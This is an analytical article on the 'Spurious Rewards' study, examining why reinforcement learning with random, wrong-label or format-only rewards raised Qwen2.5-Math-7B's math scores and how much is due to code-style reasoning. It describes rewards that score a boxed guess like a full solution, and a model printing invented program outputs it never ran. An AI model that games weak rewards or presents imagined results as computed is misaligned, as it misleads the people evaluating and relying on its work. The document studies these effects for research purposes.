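# Code-style reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math and its growth under reinforcement learning with spurious rewards

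## What code reasoning is and how the model was trained

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a language model with seven billion parameters that the Qwen team at Alibaba built for mathematics and released with open weights in 2024. When given a competition problem, it often writes a short Python program in its answer and then writes what the program would print, although it has no interpreter to run the code. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, call this code reasoning. They found that during reinforcement learning the share of the model's answers containing code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%, and its test scores rose too, even when rewards were assigned at random or given for wrong answers.

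Researchers disagree about what the climb means. Shao and colleagues think that training got the model to make more use of an ability it already had (elicitation). In the plain-language summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML, they write that amplifying the habit can raise scores "even without teaching the model new reasoning skills". *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the climb to contamination, meaning that the model had seen test problems in its training data. If so, the code may do little more than accompany recall. The starting score may also have been too low because of how people measured it, in which case training mostly corrected for a measurement error. All three explanations could be partly true.

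### Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model answers a question, something scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the version that made chat assistants usable, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

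*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant of reinforcement learning that replaces the reward model with a verification function. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the term for any reinforcement learning against signals that a program can check. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference answer, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the working, so a correct final answer earns 1 whether the model reasoned in English, wrote Python or guessed.

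Shao and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards for the model's other answers to the same question, whereas older methods such as PPO, which *Tulu 3* used, need a separate estimate of the expected reward.

One step runs as follows. The model writes 16 answers to a question, sampling at random so that they differ; each sampled answer is a rollout. The reward function gives each rollout a 0 or a 1. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives every rollout an "advantage":

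$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 are right instead, each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The rarer an outcome is among the 16 answers, whether right or wrong, the larger the absolute value of its advantage.

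The update then changes the model's parameters so as to increase the sum, over all the tokens in all the rollouts, of

$$\rho_t \, \hat{A}_i, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\text{the token's probability now}}{\text{its probability when the model sampled the rollout}}$$

Tokens in answers with a positive advantage get a push upwards, and tokens in answers with a negative advantage get a push downwards. (GRPO also limits how much a token's change can count, through a rule called clipping, which turns out to matter a great deal for random rewards.)

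GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, including both the line that solved the problem and the `import math` above it. Training therefore reinforces any habit that is more common in rewarded answers than in unrewarded ones, whether or not it helped. As a result, a reward based only on the final answer can change how often a model writes Python.

The advantages within a group also add up to zero. If all sixteen answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If a coin flip decides the rewards, each answer's advantage is zero on average, whatever the answer contains. This arithmetic alone suggests that a model trained on coin flips should drift randomly and not improve.

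The model generated 1,024 rollouts for each batch of 64 questions, and the algorithm split these into eight updates of 128 rollouts each. Many GRPO set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Shao and colleagues left it out, partly because it would have complicated their analysis of the rewards' effects. A run took about a day on eight A100 GPUs.

### Five rewards and what they gained

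The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. For the main test, Shao and colleagues used MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems from the larger MATH benchmark, and counted one answer per problem. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.4% correctly. The researchers then trained it several times from the same starting point, changing only the reward. The table below shows the scores after 300 steps, with each gain added to the starting score in the last column.

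| Reward | An answer earns 1 when... | Gain (points) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | it matches the reference answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect label | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
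| Format | it contains a non-empty `\boxed{}` | 13.8 | 63.2% |

The majority-vote result is the least surprising of the four alternatives. When a model is right about half the time, its most common answer will often be correct, so those labels are informative about the right answer even though no human supplied them. The format reward does not depend on correctness. It trains the model to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that Qwen's standard instructions specify.

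For the incorrect-label reward, the researchers ran the majority vote over the training set and kept only the questions on which the vote was wrong. The labels are therefore mistakes that this model is prone to make, and a rollout that solves the problem correctly earns 0. Training on these labels still gained 24 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that the reward may still favour mostly sound reasoning, because many of the wrong labels are close to the true values. They also suggest that it may act as a format reward, because a rollout earns nothing unless the checker can extract its answer and compare it with the label. Format probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since rewarding it directly gained ten points less.

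Guesses of that kind cannot apply to the random reward, because it does not depend on the answer. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clipping rule caused the gains, but left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they moved the clipping explanation into the abstract, alongside a blunter warning that gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

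On a 500-question test, one problem is worth 0.2 points, so the random reward's gain comes to about 107 extra problems solved, which is too many to attribute to luck in sampling the answers. The final scores are averages over ten neighbouring training steps, which removes some of the noise, while the starting score is a single raw measurement. The baseline is less reliable than the final scores. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the Qwen team's own account of the model, gives a score of 55.4% on the MATH benchmark with four worked examples in the prompt. The two figures come from different sets of questions and different prompts, so they aren't directly comparable, but 49.4% was clearly not the best the model could do before training.

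### An answer in code

In code reasoning, a model writes Python in its answer and predicts the output without running the code. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with a question picked at random from MATH-500, which is to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form.

The model first writes the distance formula and substitutes the coordinates. It then writes that it will compute the result using Python, followed by a dozen or so lines of code that import the `math` library, store the coordinates, take the differences `dx` and `dy`, compute `distance = math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)`, and print the value. Directly below the program, it writes an output line, 10.816653826391969.

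No program produced that number. The model generated it token by token, as it generated the words around it, and the number is right to fourteen decimal places. The model goes on to remark that the distance is approximately 10.82 and that it still needs the exact form, and it returns to the formula:

$$\sqrt{(-6)^2 + 9^2} = \sqrt{36 + 81} = \sqrt{117} = \sqrt{9 \cdot 13} = 3\sqrt{13}$$

The final answer, 3√13, is correct.

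The Python contributed nothing to that answer, though. The answer had to be a radical, the program gave a decimal, and the model then found the radical by ordinary algebra. The code also contributes nothing to the answer in another example from *Spurious Rewards*, where the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It works out the radius and angle in prose and only then writes code to confirm them. In a third example, the answer does depend on the imagined output. Asked for 999 in base six, the model writes a correct conversion method and then "prints" 4323, where a real interpreter would have printed 4343.

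The label "code reasoning" covers both answers that rely on code for the solution and answers in which the code contributes little. Shao and colleagues tracked code reasoning during training by measuring the percentage of answers containing the string "python", which the following sections call the code share. This percentage is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of answer, because it doesn't measure whether the program was any good or whether the model used the result.

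### What the model had read

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, meaning it has been pre-trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text but has had none of the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. If it reasons in code before any reinforcement learning, the habit must come from the pre-training text or from the prompt.

Yang and colleagues outline the text used to train Qwen2.5-Math, and their description shows that it included code. They started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model, which they preferred to its predecessor partly because it was better at generating code. They then continued pre-training on Qwen Math Corpus v2, which has more than a trillion tokens. The first version of the corpus had 700 billion tokens, drawn from mathematical web pages, code snippets, encyclopedias, exam questions and synthetic problems. For the second, they added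 more synthetic data and more material from web documents, books and code repositories.

The team also reports trying to keep test problems out of the pre-training data. It discarded passages that shared a run of 13 tokens with text from benchmarks such as MATH if the longest common subsequence was also above 0.6 of the text. It removed some of MATH's own training problems because they were too similar to test problems. The contamination tests check whether this filter missed anything.

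Yang and colleagues also describe training on tool use, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the assistant they built on top of the base model. It learned what they call tool-integrated reasoning, in which the model writes code, a real Python interpreter runs it, and the output goes back into the text for the model to use. The fine-tuning data for this covered 190,000 problems with known answers and another 205,000 synthetic ones. Shao and colleagues ran their main experiments on the base model, and Yang and colleagues report that the tool-use data came after that model was finished. The data therefore wouldn't explain the base model's code reasoning, even though an answer with a program and an output line looks just like a tool-use transcript with the tool missing.

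Such transcripts might have got in earlier, through the synthetic data in the second corpus. The team made that data with its previous assistant, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct. In the introduction to their report, Yang and colleagues write that the Qwen2-Math assistants had trained only on English step-by-step solutions in prose, which would rule this out. But in the pre-training section they write that they had further trained this particular model with the steps of their post-training section, which include the tool-use data. It's therefore unclear whether the model wrote Python into its synthetic solutions. Yang and colleagues also don't give the proportion of code in the corpus, or say whether programs there appeared next to their printed outputs, the arrangement that would teach a model to continue a program with a plausible result. The team released its models and evaluation scripts but not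 the corpus, so outsiders can't check.

Shao and colleagues offer what they call a conjecture: the model saw many code-assisted solutions to mathematics problems during pre-training. They infer this from its behaviour. The model predicts long numerical outputs with surprising precision, and it keeps writing similar code when the numbers in a familiar question change, but stops using code when the question is retold as a different story. They think this last observation suggests that a question triggers the habit when its wording resembles training examples that came with code. This is a reasonable guess, and it is compatible with everything Yang and colleagues disclose. But it rests on a handful of printed examples, and a model that had memorised particular benchmark problems and their solutions might also behave differently when the wording changed.

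## Code share and accuracy tracked during training

Shao and colleagues recorded the share of answers that used code and the MATH-500 score throughout each training run. The two curves fit their view that training drew out a strategy the model was already good at. A problem-by-problem breakdown of the same runs fits that view less well, because accuracy rose more for answers without code than for answers with it.

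### Counting the answers with code

The code share is based on a search for the word "python" in each answer. This should find most programs, because a block of Python code usually opens with a line containing that word in lower case. The search would also count an answer that mentions Python but contains no program, and it would miss a program in an unlabelled block.

*Spurious Rewards* gives no error rate for the search. A constant error wouldn't matter much, since it could not make a flat code share appear to rise by 25 points, but an error that changed during training could. For example, if training changed how the model labels its code blocks, the measured code share would change even if the model wrote as many programs as before.

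Before training, the search found code in 325 of the 500 answers, a code share of 65.0%. Of those 325 answers, 198 were right, which is 60.9%. *Spurious Rewards* gives three different figures for the accuracy of the other 175: 28.0% in the introduction, 35.0% in a table comparing models, and 29% in an appendix (which also puts the accuracy with code at 64%). Only the first is consistent with the overall score:

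$$0.65 \times 60.9\% + 0.35 \times 28.0\% = 49.4\%$$

That corresponds to 198 correct out of 325 answers with code and 49 out of 175 without, or 247 out of 500 overall. Either of the other versions would put the starting score at nearly 52%. The 35.0% may be a mistake, since it is also the proportion of answers without code.

The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which the Qwen team trained on the same corpus, started with a code share of 53.6%. Its answers were right 52.6% of the time with code and 17.2% without. These figures agree with its overall starting score of 36.2%.

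In both models, answers with code were correct 33 to 35 percentage points more often than answers without it. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the code is "not merely superficial". But each model determined which questions got code. If it tended to write Python for easier questions, answers with code would be correct more often even if the code didn't help.

### The curves

Under four of the five rewards, the 7B model's code share jumped to around 90% within the first 15 steps. The plots are smoothed over ten steps, so the exact timing of the jump is blurred. Under the random reward, code share climbed more gradually, to a high of 95.6%. Accuracy also rose clearly under every reward in the first 50 steps.

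The speed of the jump is evidence that training elicited an existing habit. Fifteen steps is very little training for learning a new way of doing mathematics, but it could be enough to make a model reason in code more often when it already did so in two answers out of three. The speed doesn't show whether reasoning in code helps.

Under the ground-truth reward, the code share rose sharply at first, as it did under the other rewards, then gradually fell while accuracy kept improving. By step 150, fewer than half of the answers contained code, a smaller share than before training, and the model solved 78.2% of the problems correctly. The table below shows the figures at step 150 for all five rewards. Its last two columns are calculated from the counts that Shao and colleagues give for each group of problems.

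| Reward | Code share | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.0% | 49.4% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Ground truth | 47.4% | 78.2% | 73.8% | 82.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.4% | 76.4% | 74.0% | 82.6% |
| Incorrect label | 86.0% | 73.6% | 72.1% | 82.9% |
| Format | 93.2% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 76.5% |
| Random | 82.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 80.0% |

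These accuracies differ from the scores after 300 steps because they were measured halfway through training. By step 300, the random run had gained almost six more points, and the format run, which had been near its best, had dropped to 63.2%.

Code share and accuracy rise together in every run except the ground-truth run. If accuracy depended on writing code, it should have fallen in that run once the model began to write less code, but it did not. The majority-vote run shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Its code share was also well below its early peak by step 150, and it had the second-best score. Excluding the random run, the rewards with higher code shares had lower accuracy.

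Shao and colleagues noticed that code use fell under ground-truth rewards. They suggest that correct labels teach the model real knowledge, which improves its answers in ordinary language and so leads it to use less code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which studied the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, also found that ground-truth rewards reduced code use, while format and random rewards had no significant effect on it.

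The last column of the table casts doubt on the "real knowledge" explanation, or at least suggests that it is incomplete. Accuracy on answers without code rose from 28.0% to 82.1% under the ground-truth reward and to 80.0% under the random reward. The two final figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ground-truth run left 263 answers without code and the random run only 90. Even so, an improvement of that size evidently doesn't require correct labels.

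The same column shows that before training, answers with code did far better than answers without it. At step 150, answers with code did worse in all five runs.

### Four groups of problems

To find out where the gains came from, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 problems by how the model answered them before training and at step 150. They call an answer without code "language", which gives four groups:

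- code-to-code, where both answers contain code
- code-to-language, where only the earlier answer does
- language-to-code, where only the later answer does
- language-to-language, where neither does

They then worked out how much of the total gain each group supplied, a quantity they call the partial contribution score. For a group of problems $d$ within the whole test set $D$, it is

$$C_d = \frac{\sum_{x \in d} \left( \mathbb{I}[x_t \text{ correct}] - \mathbb{I}[x_0 \text{ correct}] \right)}{\sum_{x \in D} \left( \mathbb{I}[x_t \text{ correct}] - \mathbb{I}[x_0 \text{ correct}] \right)}$$

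Here $x_0$ is the answer to a problem before training and $x_t$ is the answer afterwards. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the increase in correct answers within the group, and the denominator is the increase overall. The four scores add up to 100%, and a group with fewer correct answers after training has a negative score.

The 7B model gained an average of 23.5 points across the five rewards by step 150. Language-to-code problems accounted for 58.3% of this gain, language-to-language problems for 21.4%, code-to-code problems for 11.6% and code-to-language problems for 8.6%. The 1.5B model gained an average of 28.5 points, with language-to-code problems accounting for 78.7% and language-to-language problems for 16.5%. Shao and colleagues conclude that much of the gain from spurious rewards comes from "eliciting the right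 reasoning strategy".

The average for the 7B model combines very different runs. The next table gives the number of problems in each group, with the net change in correct answers in brackets.

| Reward | Code-to-code | Code-to-language | Language-to-code | Language-to-language | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 165 (+14) | 160 (+32) | 72 (+36) | 103 (+62) | +144 |
| Majority vote | 243 (+24) | 82 (+14) | 119 (+68) | 56 (+29) | +135 |
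| Incorrect label | 301 (+28) | 24 (+4) | 129 (+71) | 46 (+18) | +121 |
| Format | 314 (+21) | 11 (−2) | 152 (+83) | 23 (+8) | +110 |
| Random | 268 (−9) | 57 (+7) | 142 (+64) | 33 (+16) | +78 |

With the ground-truth reward, problems where the model switched from language to code accounted for a quarter of the accuracy gain, and problems where it never used code accounted for 43%. With the random reward, problems where it switched to code accounted for 82% of the gain.

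Four of the group sizes in this table differ from those in the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*. The figure there gives 24, 129 and 56 for the last three groups in the random run, the same numbers it gives for the incorrect-label run. They don't add up to the random run's totals beside them, which are 325 answers with code before training and 410 after. Since 268 problems had code both times, 57 must have had it only before training and 142 only after, which leaves 33 that never had it.

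The accuracies confirm this. The figure gives 93.9% for the language-to-language group after training, which is 31 out of 33 and isn't a possible score out of 56. By the same reasoning, the incorrect-label run had 46 language-to-language problems, not 56. With these corrections, the averages exactly match those Shao and colleagues report, so the errors seem to be only in the figure's labels.

### The random-reward run in detail

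The random reward is the most useful case for judging the code explanation, because the reward itself could not have taught the model to solve problems. At step 150, the results were as follows.

| Group | Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-to-code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code-to-language | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Language-to-code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
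| Language-to-language | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

The 78 extra correct answers account for the rise in accuracy from 49.4% to 65.0%, or 15.6 points. Where the model used code both before and after training, it got nine fewer answers right out of 268, which may well be chance. Across all answers with code, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 61.7%. This fits the elicitation reading very well, because a random reward that makes the model use code more often without making it better at using code should produce this result.

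There is a direct way to calculate how much a more common habit could achieve by itself. Suppose training had changed nothing except how often the model wrote code, so that answers with code stayed at 60.9% and answers without it at 28.0%. Raising the code share from 65% to 82% would then give

$$0.82 \times 60.9\% + 0.18 \times 28.0\% = 55.0\%$$

This is a gain of 5.6 points, or 36% of the actual gain. The same calculation predicts 9.3 of the 22.0 points gained under the format reward, 6.9 of 24.2 under incorrect labels, and 2.4 of 27.0 under majority vote. Because the code share fell in the ground-truth run, the calculation predicts a loss of nearly six points there, but the model gained 28.8.

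If every answer used code and answers with code kept their starting accuracy, the model would score 60.9%. All five runs had passed that score by step 150, so a higher code share alone can't explain their full gains.

### Why the two calculations disagree

For the random run, the contribution score attributes 82% of the gain to problems that switched to code, while the calculation with fixed accuracies attributes only 36% to the rising code share. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The contribution score counts every improvement on a language-to-code problem, whatever caused it. If the model switches to Python on a problem but gets it right because it stopped making an unrelated mistake, the score still counts the extra correct answer as a language-to-code gain.

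The fixed-accuracy calculation counts only the effect of problems switching to or from code. Each problem that switches to code adds, on average, 0.33 of a correct answer (the difference between 60.9% and 28.0%), and each problem that switches away subtracts the same amount. In the random run, the 142 problems that switched to code should have added about 47 correct answers, and the 57 that switched away should have subtracted about 19. The predicted net gain is 28 correct answers, which leaves 50 of the actual gain of 78 unexplained.

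Several groups of problems contributed to those 50. The language-to-code problems added 64 correct answers instead of the predicted 47. The problems that never involved code added 16 when the prediction was no change. The code-to-language problems contributed the most, gaining 7 correct answers when the prediction was a loss of 19. Switching away from code did not reduce accuracy on these problems overall, which counts against the view that code made the answers good.

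The 1.5B model shows more clearly that the contribution score includes more than the effect of switching to code. If all of its answers without code had switched to code, at the accuracy its code answers had before training, the model would have gained 16.4 points. But language-to-code problems supplied about 22 points, or 78.7% of an average gain of 28.5 points. Either those problems were unusually easy to solve with code, or the answers had also improved in some other way.

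The fixed-accuracy calculation also has a weakness, because the choice of accuracies to hold fixed is arbitrary. With those from the end of the random run instead (61.7% with code and 80.0% without), raising the code share from 65% to 82% would lower the model's score from 68.1% to 65.0%. This doesn't show that code does harm, because the 90 answers without code at the end came from a small set of problems that may have been better solved without it. But the estimated effect of the extra code changes sign depending on which accuracies are held fixed, so these counts can't determine what the effect was.

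### What was wrong with the answers without code

The problems that the model first answered without code were probably no harder than the rest, even though it initially solved only 28.0% of them. By step 150 of the random run, it was solving 129 of these 175 problems (74%), up from 49. On the 325 problems that it had first answered with code, it went from 198 correct answers to 196 (60%), so the entire gain came from the 175. In the other four runs, too, the model finished with a higher score on the problems it had first answered without code than on the rest.

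So the model was able to solve these problems, and the fault was in its answers. Accuracy also improved on problems that the model answered without code both before and after training, and writing Python cannot explain that improvement. With random rewards, the number of correct answers in this language-to-language group rose from 15 to 31 out of 33. With ground-truth rewards, it rose from 29 to 91 out of 103.

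Repetition is a likely reason that answers without code are less accurate, since an answer stuck in a loop may never reach a final result. Shao and colleagues observe that the Qwen2.5-Math models are more prone to repetition than Llama or OLMo models, and that their answers with code often don't have this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that on MATH-500, up to about 20% of the 7B model's answers and 40% of the 1.5B model's answers ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model.

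Twenty per cent of 500 answers is 100. If those were concentrated among the 175 answers without code, they could account for a large part of the 126 that were wrong. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups of researchers may have used different evaluation settings. It is consistent with the difference between the two models, though, since the 1.5B model repeated itself more and was less accurate without code.

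Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong because of their format, since the automatic checker looks for a result inside `\boxed{}`. *One Training Example* offers some evidence against a large effect. It used another language model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether each answer contained the correct result anywhere, and the accuracy was very close to the automatic checker's. Prompt wording also shifts the starting score considerably, so the 28.0% may partly reflect the instructions Shao and colleagues gave the model.

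If broken answers are the main reason for the low starting score, code could still have contributed to the gain. An answer that sets out a program and then its output has a clear structure and a natural place to stop, so switching to code might help the model avoid repeating itself. Code would then have helped more by getting the model to finish its answers than by improving its mathematics. Alternatively, training may have directly reduced repetition in all kinds of answers while the code share also rose. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding the model merely for not repeating itself also improved its scores, so a direct effect is at least possible.

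### What correlation and selection leave open

The ground-truth run allows a nearly fair comparison between answering with and without code. Of the problems the model first answered without code, it switched to code on 72 and did not on 103. Its initial accuracy was almost the same on both groups, at 27.8% and 28.2% respectively. By step 150, accuracy had risen to 77.8% on the problems where it switched and 88.3% on the rest. This suggests that the model, when trained with correct labels, did not need code to improve on its poor start and may have done slightly better without it.

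But this comparison can't isolate the effect of code, because the groups depend on which form of answer the model used for each problem as it trained. Training with correct labels reinforces whichever form works on a given question, so the prose group may have filled up with questions that suit prose. In the random-reward run, the groups differed from the start. The 33 problems that stayed in prose began at 45.5% accuracy, while the 142 that switched to code began at 23.9%. Measuring code's effect requires holding the problem fixed and controlling the form of the answer, as Shao and colleagues did in separate experiments that forced or forbade code.

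The match between the curves over time has a similar limitation, because reinforcement learning changes many features of a model's answers at once, and any feature that rises steadily will correlate with a rising score. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues already cautioned that code reasoning was an illuminating case study and not a complete explanation. In their ICML summary, they describe it as "correlated with better math performance".

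The curves also cannot distinguish reasoning from recall, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes as the explanation. A model that had memorised the answer to a MATH-500 problem could give it after writing either Python or prose, and the search for "python" would put the two responses in different groups even though both answers came from memory. The improvement on problems that never involved code is equally compatible with better recall and with fewer broken answers.

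## Experiments that force or forbid code

Shao and colleagues tested whether code causes the higher scores by changing how often the model wrote it. They reasoned that if more code was a main cause of the gains from spurious rewards, making the model write more of it should raise the score, and penalising it should shrink the gains. Forcing more code did raise the score for both Qwen2.5-Math models. The prediction about penalising code held clearly for the format reward but only in part for incorrect labels.

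### Fixing the first sentence

In the simplest of these experiments, the researchers made every answer begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" and let the model write the rest. This involves no training, so any large change in a model's MATH-500 score must come from the new opening and its effect on the rest of the answer. The researchers tested the two Qwen2.5-Math models, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, two of Meta's Llama models, and two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI.

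| Model | Change (points) | Score with the Python opening | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

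For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sentence added 75 correct answers out of 500, which raised the score by 15 points to 64.4%. The model reached a similar score, 65.0%, after 150 steps of training with random rewards. That training eventually gained 21.4 points, so the sentence alone produced 70% as large a gain. The random-reward run still finished 6.4 points above the sentence's score, and the ground-truth run finished 14.1 points above it, so training also had an effect that the sentence did not.

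The test also addresses a weakness in the tracking data, where code use was left to the model and the questions it answered with code may have been easier. If they were, forcing code on the other questions too should have given an overall score below 60.9%, the model's accuracy when it used code unprompted. The score was higher. If the 325 problems first answered with code stayed at 198 correct, the other 175 must have gone from 49 correct to 124. The 1.5B model also did better with forced code (60.4%) than when it used code unprompted (52.6%). Easier questions are therefore unlikely to explain why answers with code were more accurate before training.

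However, the sentence must have hurt accuracy in some way besides raising the share of answers with code. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Switching the remaining 7.8% of answers to code should therefore have lowered its accuracy by about 1.7 points, but accuracy fell by 19.4. Perhaps the sentence made the model more likely to write a program and stop, as a model used to a real interpreter might.

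If a fixed opening can lower scores for reasons that have little to do with the amount of code, it can presumably raise them the same way. The natural control would be another opening of similar length that doesn't mention Python, such as "Let's solve this using algebra", but Shao and colleagues don't report one. This control matters especially for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score is very sensitive to the text around a question. Even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised its score to 68.8%, higher than the Python sentence did.

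The two Llama models never wrote code unprompted, so it isn't surprising that they did badly when they had to solve problems in Python with no interpreter. The OLMo2 models solved only 6 and 14 fewer problems, which could be chance. It is odd that Qwen2.5-1.5B gained ten points from a strategy it never used unprompted. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may be better at code reasoning than Qwen2.5-7B, but they are unsure why the two should differ when they had the same pre-training data.

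### Rewarding the word "python"

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to make the model write more code. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it contained the string "python" and 0 otherwise, whether or not it was correct.

This reward acts quickly on a model that already writes code in 65% of its answers. In a typical group of sixteen, about ten answers would contain code and six would not. The ten would each get an advantage of +0.77 and the six would each get −1.29. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code share passed 99% after just 20 steps. At that point, the reward has almost nothing left to teach, because the chance that all sixteen answers contain the string is about

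$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$$

and such a group has no effect on the model.

Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much from this training as from the fixed opening sentence (roughly 15 points for the 7B model and 24 for the 1.5B model). The other models improved little. The training did not fix how answers began, so the earlier gain is less likely to have been a quirk of one particular sentence.

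The gain under the Python reward is still weak evidence that the code itself caused the improvement, because every reward in the main experiments raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, including one assigned by coin flip. A gain would be expected even if Python contributed nothing. A better comparison would be a reward for using a word that has no bearing on the method, such as "therefore". If that also raised the score by 15 points, there would be little reason to credit the code.

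GRPO assigns credit to whole answers, so the Python reward also reinforces other features common in answers with code, such as a clear layout or a definite ending.

### Rewards that exclude code

To test the opposite prediction, Shao and colleagues combined three of their original rewards with a condition that the answer must not contain "python":

$$r_{\text{compound}} = r_{\text{original}} \times \mathbb{I}[\text{the answer does not contain "python"}]$$

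An answer that meets the original condition but includes the string earns 0. This rule was applied to the format, incorrect-label and ground-truth rewards, and the runs were followed for about 60 steps. Most of the gains in the original runs came in the first 50 steps, so 60 should be enough to see a large effect.

With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. With incorrect labels, it did as well on MATH-500 as it had without the condition. It still improved on AMC and AIME, two harder sets of American competition problems, but by less than it had without the condition. Ground-truth rewards still raised its score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed the same general pattern.

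The incorrect-label result is the best evidence that the gains don't all depend on code. In the original run with that reward, the code share rose along with the score. However, the MATH-500 score improved just as much when only answers without Python could earn the reward. Code may still have been how the model improved when it was free to use it, but the model could evidently also improve without it. Shao and colleagues suggest that this reward may also bring out other useful behaviour, such as less repetition.

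The format result is hard to interpret, although it appears to clearly support the code explanation. If the new condition had removed the code and changed nothing else, the score would have fallen from 49.4% towards 28.0%, the starting accuracy of answers without code. If the score instead stayed near where it started, the model must have become about 20 points better at answering in prose, a large improvement that the overall score would not show.

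When code is forbidden, the format reward may fail where incorrect labels succeed because it scores a boxed guess as highly as a full solution. The incorrect-label reward requires one particular answer in the box, which the model is unlikely to reach without doing some of the mathematics. Even with code allowed, the format run lost about eight points between steps 150 and 300, so this reward doesn't seem to preserve the quality of the reasoning very well.

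All three tests also rely on searching for one word. A model could avoid the penalty by writing the same program in an unlabelled block, or by writing something close to code in plain text. Shao and colleagues report test scores for these runs but not the share of responses that contained code, so it's unclear how completely the penalty removed code reasoning. The Python reward quickly made the word common, so the penalty probably made it rare within a few dozen steps.

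The no-Python condition had the opposite effect on models that use code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its answers before training, and only 21.0% of those answers were correct. Its score fell under the ordinary format and incorrect-label rewards. With the condition added, the model gained 8.9 points under the format reward and 5.5 under incorrect labels. Qwen2.5-7B also often did better with the condition than without it. Shao and colleagues think the compound rewards helped these models by suppressing code use that was hurting their performance.

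I'd expect that pattern if code affects accuracy and its effect depends on how well the model uses it.

If the Qwen2.5-Math gains came only from a general benefit of training, it would be harder to explain why the same condition removed a gain in one model and created one in another. However, there is little evidence for why OLMo2-7B-SFT improved. Before training, it gave only ten answers without code, of which 40.0% were correct.

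### Why the random reward has no such test

Shao and colleagues don't report a no-Python version of the random reward, even though such a test would be most informative there. The obvious design, flipping a coin for each answer and canceling the reward if the answer contains "python", would make the reward no longer random, because answers without code would earn 1 half the time and answers with code would earn nothing.

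Suppose ten of sixteen answers contain code, and three of the other six win their coin flips. Only those three are rewarded, so the mean reward is 3/16. Each winner gets an advantage of +2.08, and each of the other thirteen gets −0.48. On average, answers without code get +0.80 and answers with code get −0.48. If the reward depended only on coin flips, both averages would be zero over many groups. The combined reward is therefore a noisy penalty for Python, so a change in the score could come from the penalty and would be weak evidence about the effect of the coin flips.

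A clean test would have to keep code out of the answers before anyone flips a coin. Researchers could block the tokens that begin a Python program while the model is writing, or discard answers with code and sample more until they had sixteen without it. The coin flips would then carry no information about code or anything else. If the score still rose by about 20 points, code could not be the reason. (With blocked tokens, the update would also have to calculate probabilities with the block in place, or the ratio $\rho_t$ would be wrong from the start.)

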